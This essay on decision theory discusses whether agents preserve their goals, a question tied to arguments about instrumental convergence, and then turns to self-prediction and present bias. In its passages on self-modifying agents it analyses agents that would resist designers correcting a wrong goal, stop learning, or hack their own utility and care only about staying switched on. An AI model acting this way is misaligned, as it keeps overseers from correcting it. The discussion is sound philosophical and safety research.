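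### Two readings of the instrumental principle

Philosophers disagree about the logical form of the requirement in the first step, particularly about how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs.

Narrow scope: if you have a goal and believe that some means is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to take that means.

Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you have a goal and believe that some means is necessary for it, you take that means.

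Suppose a guest at a party wants to catch the last train and knows that he must leave now to catch it. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to leave. On the wide reading, it requires only that he not stay while wanting to catch the train and knowing that he must leave now. He can meet that requirement by leaving, or by deciding that he no longer wants to catch the train. The wide reading is attractive when the goal is bad, because it seems odd that rationality should require a poisoner to buy poison when he could be just as rational by giving up the murder.

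Both readings give the timing argument some support. On the wide reading, one way to comply with the principle is to give up the goal, so it would be surprising if doing that also violated it. On the narrow reading, the agent must take the means only while it has the goal. On either reading, an agent that no longer has the goal can't violate the principle by not taking the means.

But on both readings, an agent is irrational if it ignores a necessary means while it still has the goal. The guest, for example, is irrational if he stays at the party while he still wants to catch the train and knows that he is about to miss it. The scope of the principle therefore can't establish the fourth step by itself.

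### When does Marian go wrong?

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal before the second and never finish. She spends the first day painting, does not press the button, and does something else on the second day. According to the timing argument, she was never means-irrational, because on the first day she was busy painting and on the second she no longer wanted to paint.

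Critics reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she presses it. Pressing is as necessary as buying the paint. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* calls this the delay objection and answers it with an exception. Normally, an agent violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means it needs. For example, if Marian throws away her only brush tonight, she will want to finish the wall tomorrow and be unable to. The exception applies when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left unfinished, Marian no longer wants to finish it, so she never fails at a goal that she has at the time.

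This answer is wrong about where the mistake lies. An agent can fail to achieve a goal through bad luck without being means-irrational, and it can be means-irrational and still succeed by accident. Means-irrationality depends on whether the agent takes the means it believes to be necessary, which can be settled long before the outcome is known. If Marian throws away her brush tonight, she makes her mistake then, not tomorrow morning when she looks for it, and the same is true in the button case.

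The exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a father wants his children to inherit his house. He knows that he will die tonight and that they will lose the house unless he signs a will today. If he leaves the will unsigned, he will have no goals by the time his children lose the house, so he will never fail at a goal while he has it. But he would plainly be means-irrational. A defender could exclude the father by limiting the exception to cases in which the missing means is the goal itself, since a signature is not a goal. But the justification for the exception applies to him just as well as to Marian.

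On the wide-scope reading, Marian has one way to leave the button alone without violating means-rationality. She could stop wanting a blue wall before she decides, for instance because she has come to prefer white, and she would then have no reason to press. So the timing argument is right that means-rationality does not forbid people to change their minds or oblige them to return to a goal they have lost. But it does not follow that an agent may choose to lose a goal it still has, knowing that this will prevent the goal from being achieved.

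One might also question the assumption that an irrational agent must be irrational at some particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a writer might put off her book every day for a year, although no single day's delay affects whether she finishes. If Tenenbaum is right, checking an agent moment by moment, as in the timing argument, could miss this kind of irrationality. His view probably does not help much with Marian, since she has her goal for only part of the period. The objection about the button does not depend on his view, because in that objection she goes wrong at a specific moment.

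The timing argument does work for some goals, however. A man who books a Thai restaurant for Friday probably wants to eat there only if he still feels like Thai food on Friday. If he knew he would want pizza by then, he could change the booking and lose nothing he cares about, so he has no reason to protect his taste for Thai food. Similarly, if Marian wants a blue wall only on the condition that she keeps wanting it, then pressing the button is not a means to anything she wants. But someone who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible does not normally mean "for as long as I want them", and Bostrom's argument is about goals of that kind.

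### Which utility function scores tomorrow?

The difference between the two kinds of goal is easier to see in a formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the states of the world on the first and second days, let V₁ be the utility function that the agent has today, and let V₂ be the one that it will have tomorrow. The agent might maximise either of two sums:

Fixed: V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂)

Moving: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂)

Suppose a machine wants paperclips and can make ten a day. After the first day, it can keep this goal or switch to wanting cakes, in which case it will bake ten cakes on the second day. Each paperclip counts for 1 while the machine wants paperclips, and each cake counts for 1 while it wants cakes.

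| Choice | Day 1 | Day 2 | Fixed sum | Moving sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |

A machine that maximises the fixed sum will keep its goal, because the cakes are worthless by today's standard, while one that maximises the moving sum will be indifferent to whether it keeps its goal. If the two sides of the dispute are thinking of different machines, that would explain why they disagree.

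But the moving sum does not really fit the timing argument, which is supposed to show that dropping a goal is permissible whatever the new goal is. The sum produces a tie only because the machine can make as many cakes as paperclips. If it could bake fifteen cakes, switching would score 25 and it would want to switch; if it could bake only five, switching would score 15 and it would want to keep its goal. Counting failures comes closer to the timing argument, where a failure is a day on which the machine does not get what it wants on that day. Neither choice involves any failures. But a machine that counts this way has nothing to gain by making paperclips tomorrow, so it's doubtful that it wants as many paperclips as possible.

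Keeping the goal does not always score higher on the fixed sum either. If the machine has no wire left for the second day, it will make no paperclips that day whatever its goal, so both choices score 10. It can then switch to cakes without lowering its score, provided that it never gets more wire. A machine with a fixed standard protects its goal only as far as the goal affects what it will do.

### Three self-modifying agents

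Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about this comparison in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next policy directly. Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁.

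The agent estimates the value of an action by adding the expected utility of the current step to γ times the value of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they fill in this formula.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it expects to choose its later actions | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Wants to |
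| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes |

A hedonistic agent maximises a version of the moving sum, and the first theorem shows where this leads. Consider a utility function that gives 1 to every possible history. By adopting it, the agent scores 1 at every step, for a total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

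This comes to 10 if γ is 0.9. Since no step can score more than 1, it is optimal for the agent to adopt this function whatever it does in the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1 by typing a certain command. A hedonistic program would type the command and then have no reason to play chess. In the worst case, it would care only about staying switched on to keep receiving the maximum score.

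The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but does not realise that a new goal would change its behaviour. The theorem shows that this agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make at one point, because it expects its present policy to choose all its later actions either way. In the paperclip example, an ignorant machine would predict 20 paperclips whether it kept or switched its goal, although switching would produce only 10. It has no motive to change its goal, but it may do so by accident.

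The realistic agent also judges the future by its present goal, but it correctly predicts what it will do if that goal changes. According to the third theorem, if the agent's first policy is optimal by this standard, then every action it actually takes will be exactly as good by u₁ as the one its first policy would have chosen at that step, however often it replaces its policy.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse than the first one after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than the first policy. The first policy is still available, so an agent acting optimally will not choose the new one.

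Under the theorem, the agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, or adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. His proof left open whether other optimal policies make harmful changes, and Everitt and colleagues show that they do not.

They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise the quantity that measures performance. So the theorem cannot show that a rational agent must judge the future by its present goals, only what follows if it does. The other two theorems show that both parts of the definition matter. An agent that judges by its present goal without foreseeing the effects of a change may lose that goal by accident, and an agent that foresees the effects but judges them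 by its future goal will want to change its goal.

The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor what it observes depends directly on its self-modifications. This rules out most of Bostrom's exceptions. An agent with a higher-order goal cares about its own goals, so its utility depends directly on them. If other people reward an agent for having a certain goal, what it observes also depends directly on its goals. The model ignores the resources that thinking uses, so the agent never needs to simplify its utility function to save memory.

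Nor does the result carry over to agents that make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails for boundedly rational agents. The proof suggests one reason. It excludes a slightly worse policy only because the agent always picks the very best option. An agent that settles for nearly the best might adopt the slightly worse policy, which might then choose a worse one still. (The model also lets the agent foresee exactly what each new policy would do, an assumption that the tiling theorems try to relax.)

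Even where the theorem holds, it has some bad consequences. If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning.

### How often would an arbitrary agent keep its desires?

The theorem about realistic agents does not cover agents that care what their own goals are. Gallow includes them, and asks how likely an agent is to keep its desires if we know nothing about those desires. He imagines an agent called Sia and gives each possible world a number for how much she wants it. He draws these numbers at random, under three main assumptions: the expected number is the same for every world, each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and the numbers for different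 worlds are independent.

Under these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. But changing her desires also affects what she will choose later. In Gallow's example, she first decides whether to change her desires and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes them, she will choose a because of her new desires.

Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Half the time she prefers a, and changing her desires makes no difference because she will get a either way. The other half of the time she prefers b, and she should keep her desires. So keeping them is never worse and often better, as it was for the realistic agent.

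Now suppose she may also care about whether her desires have changed. She can reach three worlds: she keeps her desires and takes a, keeps them and takes b, or changes them and takes a. Keeping her desires gives her the better of the first two, while changing them gives her the third. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep them. If we also assume that the strengths of her desires for the three worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so the probability is 2/3. With nine prizes instead of two, the same reasoning gives 9/10.

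Sia is therefore biased towards keeping her desires because doing so keeps her options open. If she keeps them, she can still pick whichever prize she now likes best, whereas her changed self will pick prize a whether or not Sia now likes it. Gallow finds that, for the same reason, Sia tends to favour choices that leave her with more choices later.

His assumption that her desires for different worlds are independent is rather unrealistic. It implies that how much Sia wants a with her old desires is unrelated to how much she wants it with new ones. Most agents that want a prize would want it almost as much either way. If the difference is tiny, and equally likely to favour the old desires or the new, Sia will change her desires only when she prefers a to b and also slightly prefers to get a with new desires. That happens about a quarter of the time, so the probability that she keeps her old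 desires rises to about 3/4.

One can also doubt that an agent's desires should be treated as random. A machine trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Gallow considers this a fair concern but sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. Because he does not assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, he claims only that the bias exists in many of them, and he gives an example where it does not. Sia has two buttons and wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing either button makes her want only to push the other. If she always pushed the right button, she would keep her present goal forever and never achieve it. She does better to push the left button and lose the goal, because she will then alternate between the buttons as her desires change, pushing the left one twice in four pushes.

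## May an agent predict its own later choices when it decides?

Starting the two-step project makes sense only if the agent is likely enough to finish it, but finishing is also up to the agent. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* shows how odd it can be to estimate the chance of something one could simply decide. A man comes into some money and tells a friend that he will probably gamble it away, though he agrees that he should save it. He is only predicting what he will do, and everyone who knows him expects the same. He may well be right, but he talks about his own choice as if he had no control over it. Still, people who know that they lose their temper or put things off would be foolish to plan as if they didn't.

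### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through a case that Holly Smith published in 1978 and that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she accepts and never writes the review, the student will get no job. Nothing would prevent her from writing it, but if she accepted, she would put it off and never do it.

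In the two-step project, accepting and writing is worth 5, declining is worth 0, and accepting without writing is worth −2. Actualists hold, roughly, that an agent ought to do whatever would lead to the best result, given what it would do afterwards. They compare 0 with −2 and conclude that the professor should decline. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action it could carry out over its life, whether or not it would carry out the rest. They conclude that she should accept, because accepting is the first step towards 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, both sides can agree about what she is able to do. They disagree about whether all of it is relevant to what she ought to do now.

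Possibilism fits the natural principle that if someone ought to do two things, she ought to do each of them. If the professor ought to accept and write, then she ought to accept. Its main drawback is that it recommends accepting however bad the consequences would be. If accepting and not writing the review were worth −1,000 instead of −2, possibilists would still say that she ought to accept, even though she would not write it.

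Possibilists usually reply that the professor also has a conditional obligation to decline, *given that* she won't write the review. That is sensible, but she needs this conditional obligation when she answers the student, and it relies on a prediction that possibilism was supposed to ignore. Possibilists have a similar difficulty with advice, since a friend who knows the professor well should surely tell her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman answered that the best advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, one should not tell him to turn right. This may explain what the friend should say, but it doesn't help the professor advise herself, because she can hardly trick herself into declining while believing that she ought to accept.

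Actualists avoid these problems because they judge each step by what would follow it. But they seem to excuse people for their faults. A conscientious colleague would have a duty to accept, while the professor escapes it by being a procrastinator. In a more extreme case, a murderer could easily kill nobody, but he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today.

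Possibilists also sometimes permit choices that lead people to act worse later. Suppose Andy could spend the evening playing video games or reading an essay on charity, and could give money away tomorrow after either. Playing and then giving is as good as reading and then giving, so possibilists permit the games, even though Andy will in fact give the money away only if he reads the essay.

Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep part of both views. They said that the professor ought to accept and write the review when the options are whole courses of action, but ought to decline when the options are only what she can do right now. She cannot do both, but she can still avoid doing wrong, because if she accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that she would fail to write it, and she would have had no obligation to decline. This solution is ingenious, but it gives up the natural principle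 that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, and it leaves her with two incompatible answers to the student's request.

### What can the professor secure now?

The professor's failure could have two explanations. Perhaps she would write the review if she firmly decided to today, but she has no intention of doing so and would accept only to get rid of the student. Or perhaps, even if she sincerely decided today to write it, she would abandon the decision next week.

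| What would happen | Simple actualism | Possibilism | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would write it if she decided to today | Decline | Accept | Accept and write |
| She would not write it whatever she decided today | Decline | Accept | Decline |

Douglas Portmore's securitism, in the last column, considers only the courses of action the agent can secure now. Roughly, these are the ones it would carry out if it now had suitable intentions, together with beliefs and desires that it is permissible to have. In one of Portmore's examples, a man can ensure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner at six only by irrationally convincing himself that his life depends on it. The dinner does not count as securable at two, because that belief is not permissible.

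Securitism seems right to deny the first professor an excuse, since she only has to make up her mind. It also suggests a better definition of p in the project, as the probability that the agent will finish if it starts *with the intention of finishing*. For the first professor, this probability is close to 1, although the probability that she will write the review if she accepts in her present frame of mind is close to 0.

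Critics of securitism object that it still lets the second professor escape an obligation because of her own weakness. Jacob Ross raised a different problem. In his example, Sally, a good person, will be kidnapped and corrupted through no fault of her own. No intention she can form today would prevent her from killing at least one person five years from now, although she will be able to avoid killing anyone when the day comes. Securitism implies that killing one person then is permissible for her as of today but becomes impermissible once the day arrives.

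Part of the difficulty may be that "ought" has more than one meaning. Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought", which takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this sense, she may ought to do something wrong now if it keeps her from doing something worse later. We can then criticise the second professor for being unreliable and still think that she should decline. The practical "ought" is the one that matters when an agent is deciding whether to rely on its later self.

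### Does deciding rule out predicting?

This practical advice requires the professor to predict her own choice. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, finds it very odd for an agent to assign probabilities to acts it is still deciding on. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a strong form of this idea, that an agent should assign no probability to the options it is choosing between.

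This is somewhat plausible for the choice at hand. White imagines someone who is wondering whether to get up and judges that she will probably stay in bed. Her judgement is no reason to stay there. If she treated it as a reason to get up, and got up, she would undermine the judgement she had relied on.

Levi's main argument is about bets. An agent's betting rate for an event is the price it considers fair for a bet on the event, divided by the prize. If it considers 90 a fair price for a bet that pays 200, its rate is 0.45. Many decision theorists treat this rate as the agent's probability for the event. Suppose an agent has started the two-step project, and finishing will bring 7 more while quitting will bring 0. Someone offers the agent a bet that costs C and pays 10 if the agent finishes.

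| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 7 + 10 − C | 7 |
| Quit | −C | 0 |

At any price below 10, the agent does best by taking the bet and finishing. It will therefore pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 10, which makes its betting rate 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will finish. Levi adds that an act is not an option for an agent that is certain it won't do it. Neither quitting nor any other irrational act would then be an option, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this result by denying that the agent should have such probabilities.

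Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, an agent that doubts that it will finish has no reason to pay 10 for the bet. Levi replies that the agent in the table chooses the bet and the act together, so such doubts cannot arise.

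Levi's reply seems fair as a description of the table, but it undermines the use of bets to measure belief. A man who is about to choose a shirt will pay almost £10 for a bet that pays £10 if he wears the blue one, because he can then put it on. The price reflects his control over the result rather than how likely he thought he was to wear the blue shirt before he was offered the bet. Rabinowicz concludes that bets fail to measure probabilities when the offer of a bet changes the probability of the event. This does not show that there are no probabilities to measure.

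Levi himself grants that an agent can coherently have probabilities for their own options, but he considers them useless because the agent will choose whichever option is best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz thinks they can sometimes save effort, since I needn't spend long thinking about an option that looks unattractive and that I am very unlikely to choose. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, suggests many other uses and rejects each of the arguments for the thesis. As Vavova summarises his view, the thesis has absurd consequences and only bad arguments in its favour. One consequence is that gaps in a person's probabilities would be ordinary, because they would appear whenever anyone deliberated. This would cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the condition.

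The thesis still has defenders. Liu and Price, who count James Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek among its critics, connect it with the way people know their own present states of mind. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, without looking for evidence about herself. Similarly, someone who wants to know what she is about to choose normally thinks about what to choose.

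A person can be certain what he will decide before he has decided, though this may not be the normal case. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes a person who is considering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is sure that he will, and he is sure too because he trusts the friend's judgement. But he has not yet decided, because he does not yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects him to. As he comes to see them, he need not forget the prediction, and it will seem increasingly well founded. Being certain about the future is different from thinking that one's decisions cannot affect it. A person with a 30 percent chance of developing an incurable genetic disease may be unable to affect the outcome, even though it is uncertain. The person considering adoption is certain of an outcome that depends on his decision, because he is certain how he will decide.

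### Predicting a later choice

Even if Levi were right about the choice at hand, the professor could still predict whether she would write the review. Levi says that an agent may predict its own later choices as it would predict other people's. Spohn also allows an agent to have beliefs about future behaviour that it is not now deliberating about. The example of staying in bed depends on the person predicting the same choice they are making. Liu and Price's argument, likewise, is about knowledge of one's present state of mind.

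The separation is not quite complete, because the later choice may depend on the present one. Suppose the professor thinks that there is a 60 percent chance that she will write the review if she accepts, and no chance if she declines. If she also thinks that there is a 30 percent chance overall that she will write it, she is committed to a 50 percent chance of accepting:

P(accept) = [P(write) − P(write | decline)] / [P(write | accept) − P(write | decline)] = (0.3 − 0) / (0.6 − 0) = 0.5

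On Levi's view, she may not assign this last probability while she is deciding whether to accept, so she may not assign the 30 percent either. But she may keep the 60 percent, because it is conditional on her accepting. The number p in the two-step project is also conditional, so the thesis does not affect it.

The strong thesis does affect some ways of estimating p. The evidential reasoner who did not know whether it was a finisher or a quitter used the rates at which the two kinds start projects. With one finisher in five, those rates imply that it has a 32 percent chance of starting (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the strong thesis is right, the reasoner could not apply all of those figures to itself while deciding whether to start.

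A version of the betting argument can also be made against predicting later choices. If a woman bets today that she will go running tomorrow, the bet gives her a reason to run, so it again changes the probability it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz suggests imagining that she will forget the bet as soon as she makes it. The bet then cannot affect tomorrow's choice, and the price she will pay for it shows how likely she thinks she is to run. This doesn't work for a choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget. So even someone who insists on measuring probabilities by bets can treat present and later choices differently.

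Forbidding predictions of later choices would also make much ordinary planning impossible. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, the first player can stop immediately, and then both players get 9. If she continues, the second player chooses whether to continue, and if he does, the first player chooses again. If both continue every time, each gets 10. If either stops after her first move, both get nothing. By backward induction, she should continue, but only because she expects both of them to continue afterwards. She needs to be more than 90 percent sure of this, so she has to predict her own last move as well as the second player's.

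### Resolving to do something difficult

In 2015 the philosopher Berislav Marušić gave an argument that does apply to later choices. Suppose a smoker resolves to quit, knowing that most such attempts fail. Marušić thinks she should settle whether she will quit by considering her reasons for quitting, because quitting is up to her. If she settles it by consulting the statistics, she treats quitting as if it were not up to her, which he calls epistemic evasion. As Hieronymi presents his view, the smoker should still use the statistics in her planning, as evidence of how difficult quitting will be.

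He supports this by arguing that it seems irrational to intend to do something while believing there is a good chance one won't. So if the smoker based her belief about whether she will quit on the statistics alone, she could not rationally intend to quit, however good her reasons were. Her reasons would then count only as far as they made success likely, which gets their importance wrong.

White rejects both parts of the argument. Suppose a woman would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day, but her calls tend to end with her saying something cruel. She can predict that this will happen again and still accept that she will choose the words and be responsible for them. She denies only that she can settle *now* what she will say, since she expects to abandon any resolution she makes before the call. She could then send an email instead.

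White also argues that an agent who expects to fail can still have good reason to try. Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He expects that if he goes in to confess, he will turn round and leave without saying anything. Confessing may be so important that he should go in anyway. Likewise, in the two-step project, if finishing yields 100 instead of 10, the agent should start whenever p is greater than 2/97, or about 2 percent. Green can have good reason to take the first step whether or not he can fully intend to confess.

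Marušić is right that a record of failure is often weak evidence about a fresh attempt. The statistics on smokers include many who hardly tried, and a smoker who takes them as final may never try. But if she has prepared for the difficulty ten times and failed each time, it is hard to see why the difficulty should affect her plans but not her expectations. Hieronymi thinks the evidence can inform both. She also points out that the problem may not be difficulty. For example, writing the review might be the easiest way for the professor to help the student, if she could count on herself to do it.

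### Coping with a fault or taking advantage of it

White does not think every prediction of failure justifies a second-best choice. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will make him popular. A man on a diet similarly reasons that he will probably give up before the diet does him any good, so he may as well have the pizza.

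| Best course | Second best | Worst | Reason to prefer second best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and be kind | Send an email | Call and be cruel | Sparing the mother's feelings |
| Keep the secret | Reveal it now | Reveal it later, for nothing | Becoming popular |
| Keep to the diet | Eat the pizza | Refuse the pizza, then give up | Enjoying the pizza |

White proposes that a reason for preferring the second-best course to the worst counts only if it is not also a reason for preferring the second-best to the best. Sparing the mother's feelings passes this test, because it gives the daughter no reason to prefer an email to a kind call. Popularity fails, because it is also a reason for Pierre to reveal the secret instead of keeping it. He would be using his disloyalty to get something that a loyal friend would have to give up. White calls the test an anti-opportunism constraint. It permits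 Pierre to reveal the secret now if he would otherwise reveal it at a time when that would hurt his friend more.

The constraint handles these cases well, but it is too strict for others. The diet has the same structure as the two-step project, in which an agent that expects to quit declines to save the 2 it would spend on starting. Saving 2 is also a reason to prefer declining to starting and finishing, so it fails White's test. If it is the only reason to decline, the agent is not allowed to decline even if it has only a 1 percent chance of finishing. That is hard to accept when starting costs money. Christopher Woodard described a woman so afraid of flying that she would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Surely she shouldn't buy the ticket. But saving the fare is also a reason not to buy a ticket that she would use, so White's test excludes that reason too.

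White could reply that her reason is to avoid *wasting* money, and she would not waste it if she flew. But then the dieter can say he wants to avoid pointless hunger, and Pierre can say he wants to avoid a pointless betrayal, so the constraint would no longer rule out anything they do.

Hieronymi's account of what is wrong with Pierre handles these cases better. She thinks he is acting on the same kind of reason that would lead him to betray his friend later, one he already regards as poor. The dieter does this too, since he expects his taste for pizza to end the diet. The woman doesn't, because fear would keep her off the plane, but she declines the ticket to save money. The professor may decline for the student's sake, but if she declines because she doesn't feel like writing a review, she is giving in early to the reluctance that would have stopped her later.

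White is less sure about another case. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet, because she will probably relapse and a new one costs $10. His constraint does not rule this out, since the packet will save her money only if she fails. Yet keeping it makes failure more likely. White wonders whether people should give less weight to such savings when they conflict with an effort to do better. An expected-utility calculation may be enough to settle the case without this adjustment. If Patty has a 90 percent chance of relapsing, the packet saves her $9 on average. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw the packet away as long as doing so raises her chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point.

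### Relying on oneself by default

People do not always need an estimate of their own reliability. Hieronymi recommends looking at cases in which a person expects to do what he has good reason to do. For example, someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because he is confident that he will not back down later. His confidence is a prediction about his own will, and relying on it is not evasive. The professor's case is unhappy because she does not expect to do what she thinks she should. The best remedy is to find a way to make herself write the review, such as a bet with a colleague. If she cannot, Hieronymi thinks that she should decline.

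In a footnote, Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency, an idea she takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Unless something shows that they are wrong to do so, they can move directly from their reasons for doing something to the decision to do it, and so to the expectation that they will. They don't first need evidence that they usually do what they decide to do. On this view, an agent facing the two-step project can expect to finish because it sees that finishing will then be better than quitting. It needs to estimate p from its record only if it has reason to doubt itself.

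This is an attractive account of how most people plan a day, since they do not check their own track record before each routine task. But Hieronymi does not say how much evidence of failure removes the entitlement, or how far it still holds when the record is mixed. Suppose an agent has finished seven of its last ten projects and can now either start another or take something worth 4. If it relies completely on itself to finish, it will value starting at 5 and start. If it uses its record instead, it will value starting at 2.9 and take the 4.

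## What should an agent do now if its preferences will change?

An agent with a mixed record may have been unlucky, but many people fail more predictably, because they stop wanting to do a job when the time comes to do it. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) asks the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people would rather put the work off, even though the options haven't changed. An agent that can foresee such a change in its preferences has to decide in advance what to do about it.

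### Present bias

Economists call this pattern present bias. The usual formula for it has two parameters, β and δ, each greater than 0 and at most 1. If an agent will get utility u₀ now, u₁ in the next period, u₂ in the one after that, and so on, it values the whole series at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The parameter δ represents ordinary impatience and discounts utility by the same factor for each period of delay. The parameter β discounts all future utility by one further factor, however long the delay. An agent with β = 1 has no present bias.

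Suppose β is 1/2, δ is 1 and each hour of work costs 1. In February, both dates are in the future, so the seven hours count as 3.5 and the eight hours as 4, and the agent prefers the shorter job. On 1 April, the seven hours count as 7 and the eight hours still count as 4, so the agent waits. The agent's preference would reverse in the same way for any β below 7/8.

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals, if the weight an agent gives to a utility depends only on how far away it is. Let D(t) be the weight for a delay of t periods. Now, the agent compares utilities at delays t and t + 1 using the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t). One period later, it will compare them using D(t)/D(t − 1). If these ratios differ, the agent will change its mind about some pair of options. Its plans are therefore stable in every case only if each further period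 of delay reduces the weight by the same factor δ, so that D(t) = δᵗ, which is exponential discounting. Crawford (2012) points out in *Behavioural Economics* that an exponential discounter that prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. With present bias, the ratio is βδ for the first period of delay and δ for every later one, so the agent may change its mind as a date becomes the present.

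A stable plan can be imprudent. Someone who discounts the future so steeply that she never saves can still be consistent, because she never planned to save.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose that the two-step project now costs 1 to start and 4 to finish, and that finishing it brings a later reward of 7. These figures come from Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. If we weight every period equally, the finished project is worth 2. An agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 sees it differently at each decision point:

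| Decision point | Value of finishing | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | −1 + ½(−4 + 7) = 0.5 | 0 (decline) |
| After starting | −4 + ½ × 7 = −0.5 | 0 (quit) |

The agent wants to start and finish, but once it has started, it will want to quit. What it does depends on how it chooses:

- A **naive** agent compares all the plans still open to it by its present preferences, assuming that it will carry out whichever one it picks. It takes the first step of the best plan and repeats the comparison at the next decision point. Here it starts, quits and loses 1.
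- A **sophisticated** agent uses backward induction to predict its later choices, given the preferences it will have at each point. Among the plans that it would actually carry out, it picks the best by its present preferences. Here it declines and gets 0.
- A **resolute** agent picks the best plan by its preferences at the start. It then follows that plan even at points where it has come to prefer something else. Here it starts, finishes and gains 2.

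The naive and sophisticated agents have the same preferences and differ only in what they believe about their later choices. The resolute agent differs from both in how it chooses once it has a plan.

### Four Saturdays at the cinema

In this example, the sophisticated agent does better than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this is not always true by using the same four numbers first as costs and then as rewards.

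A local cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after, and a film with Johnny Depp on the fourth Saturday. Seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A woman has to write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report will bring her the same reward at work whenever she writes it, so she only has to compare the values of the films she would miss. Again, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Without present bias, she would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the mediocre film.

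| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as a naive person sees it | Naive choice | Cost of waiting, as a sophisticated person sees it | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (write on Saturday 2) | Wait | 2.5 (write on Saturday 2) | Wait |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (write on Saturday 3) | Wait | 6.5 (write on Saturday 4) | Write |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (write on Saturday 4) | Wait | 6.5 (write on Saturday 4) | Would wait |
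| 4 | 13 | None | Write | None | Would write |

If she is naive, she thinks each week that she will write the report a little later, and she misses the Depp film, which is the best one. If she is sophisticated, she realises on the second Saturday that she would not write it on the third. Waiting would mean missing the Depp film, which she counts as a loss of 6.5, so she writes the report that day and loses only 5. On the first Saturday she can safely wait, because she knows she will be worried enough to write it a week later.

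Now suppose she has no report to write, but has a coupon for one film and cannot afford any others. The numbers are rewards, and without present bias she would wait for the film worth 13.

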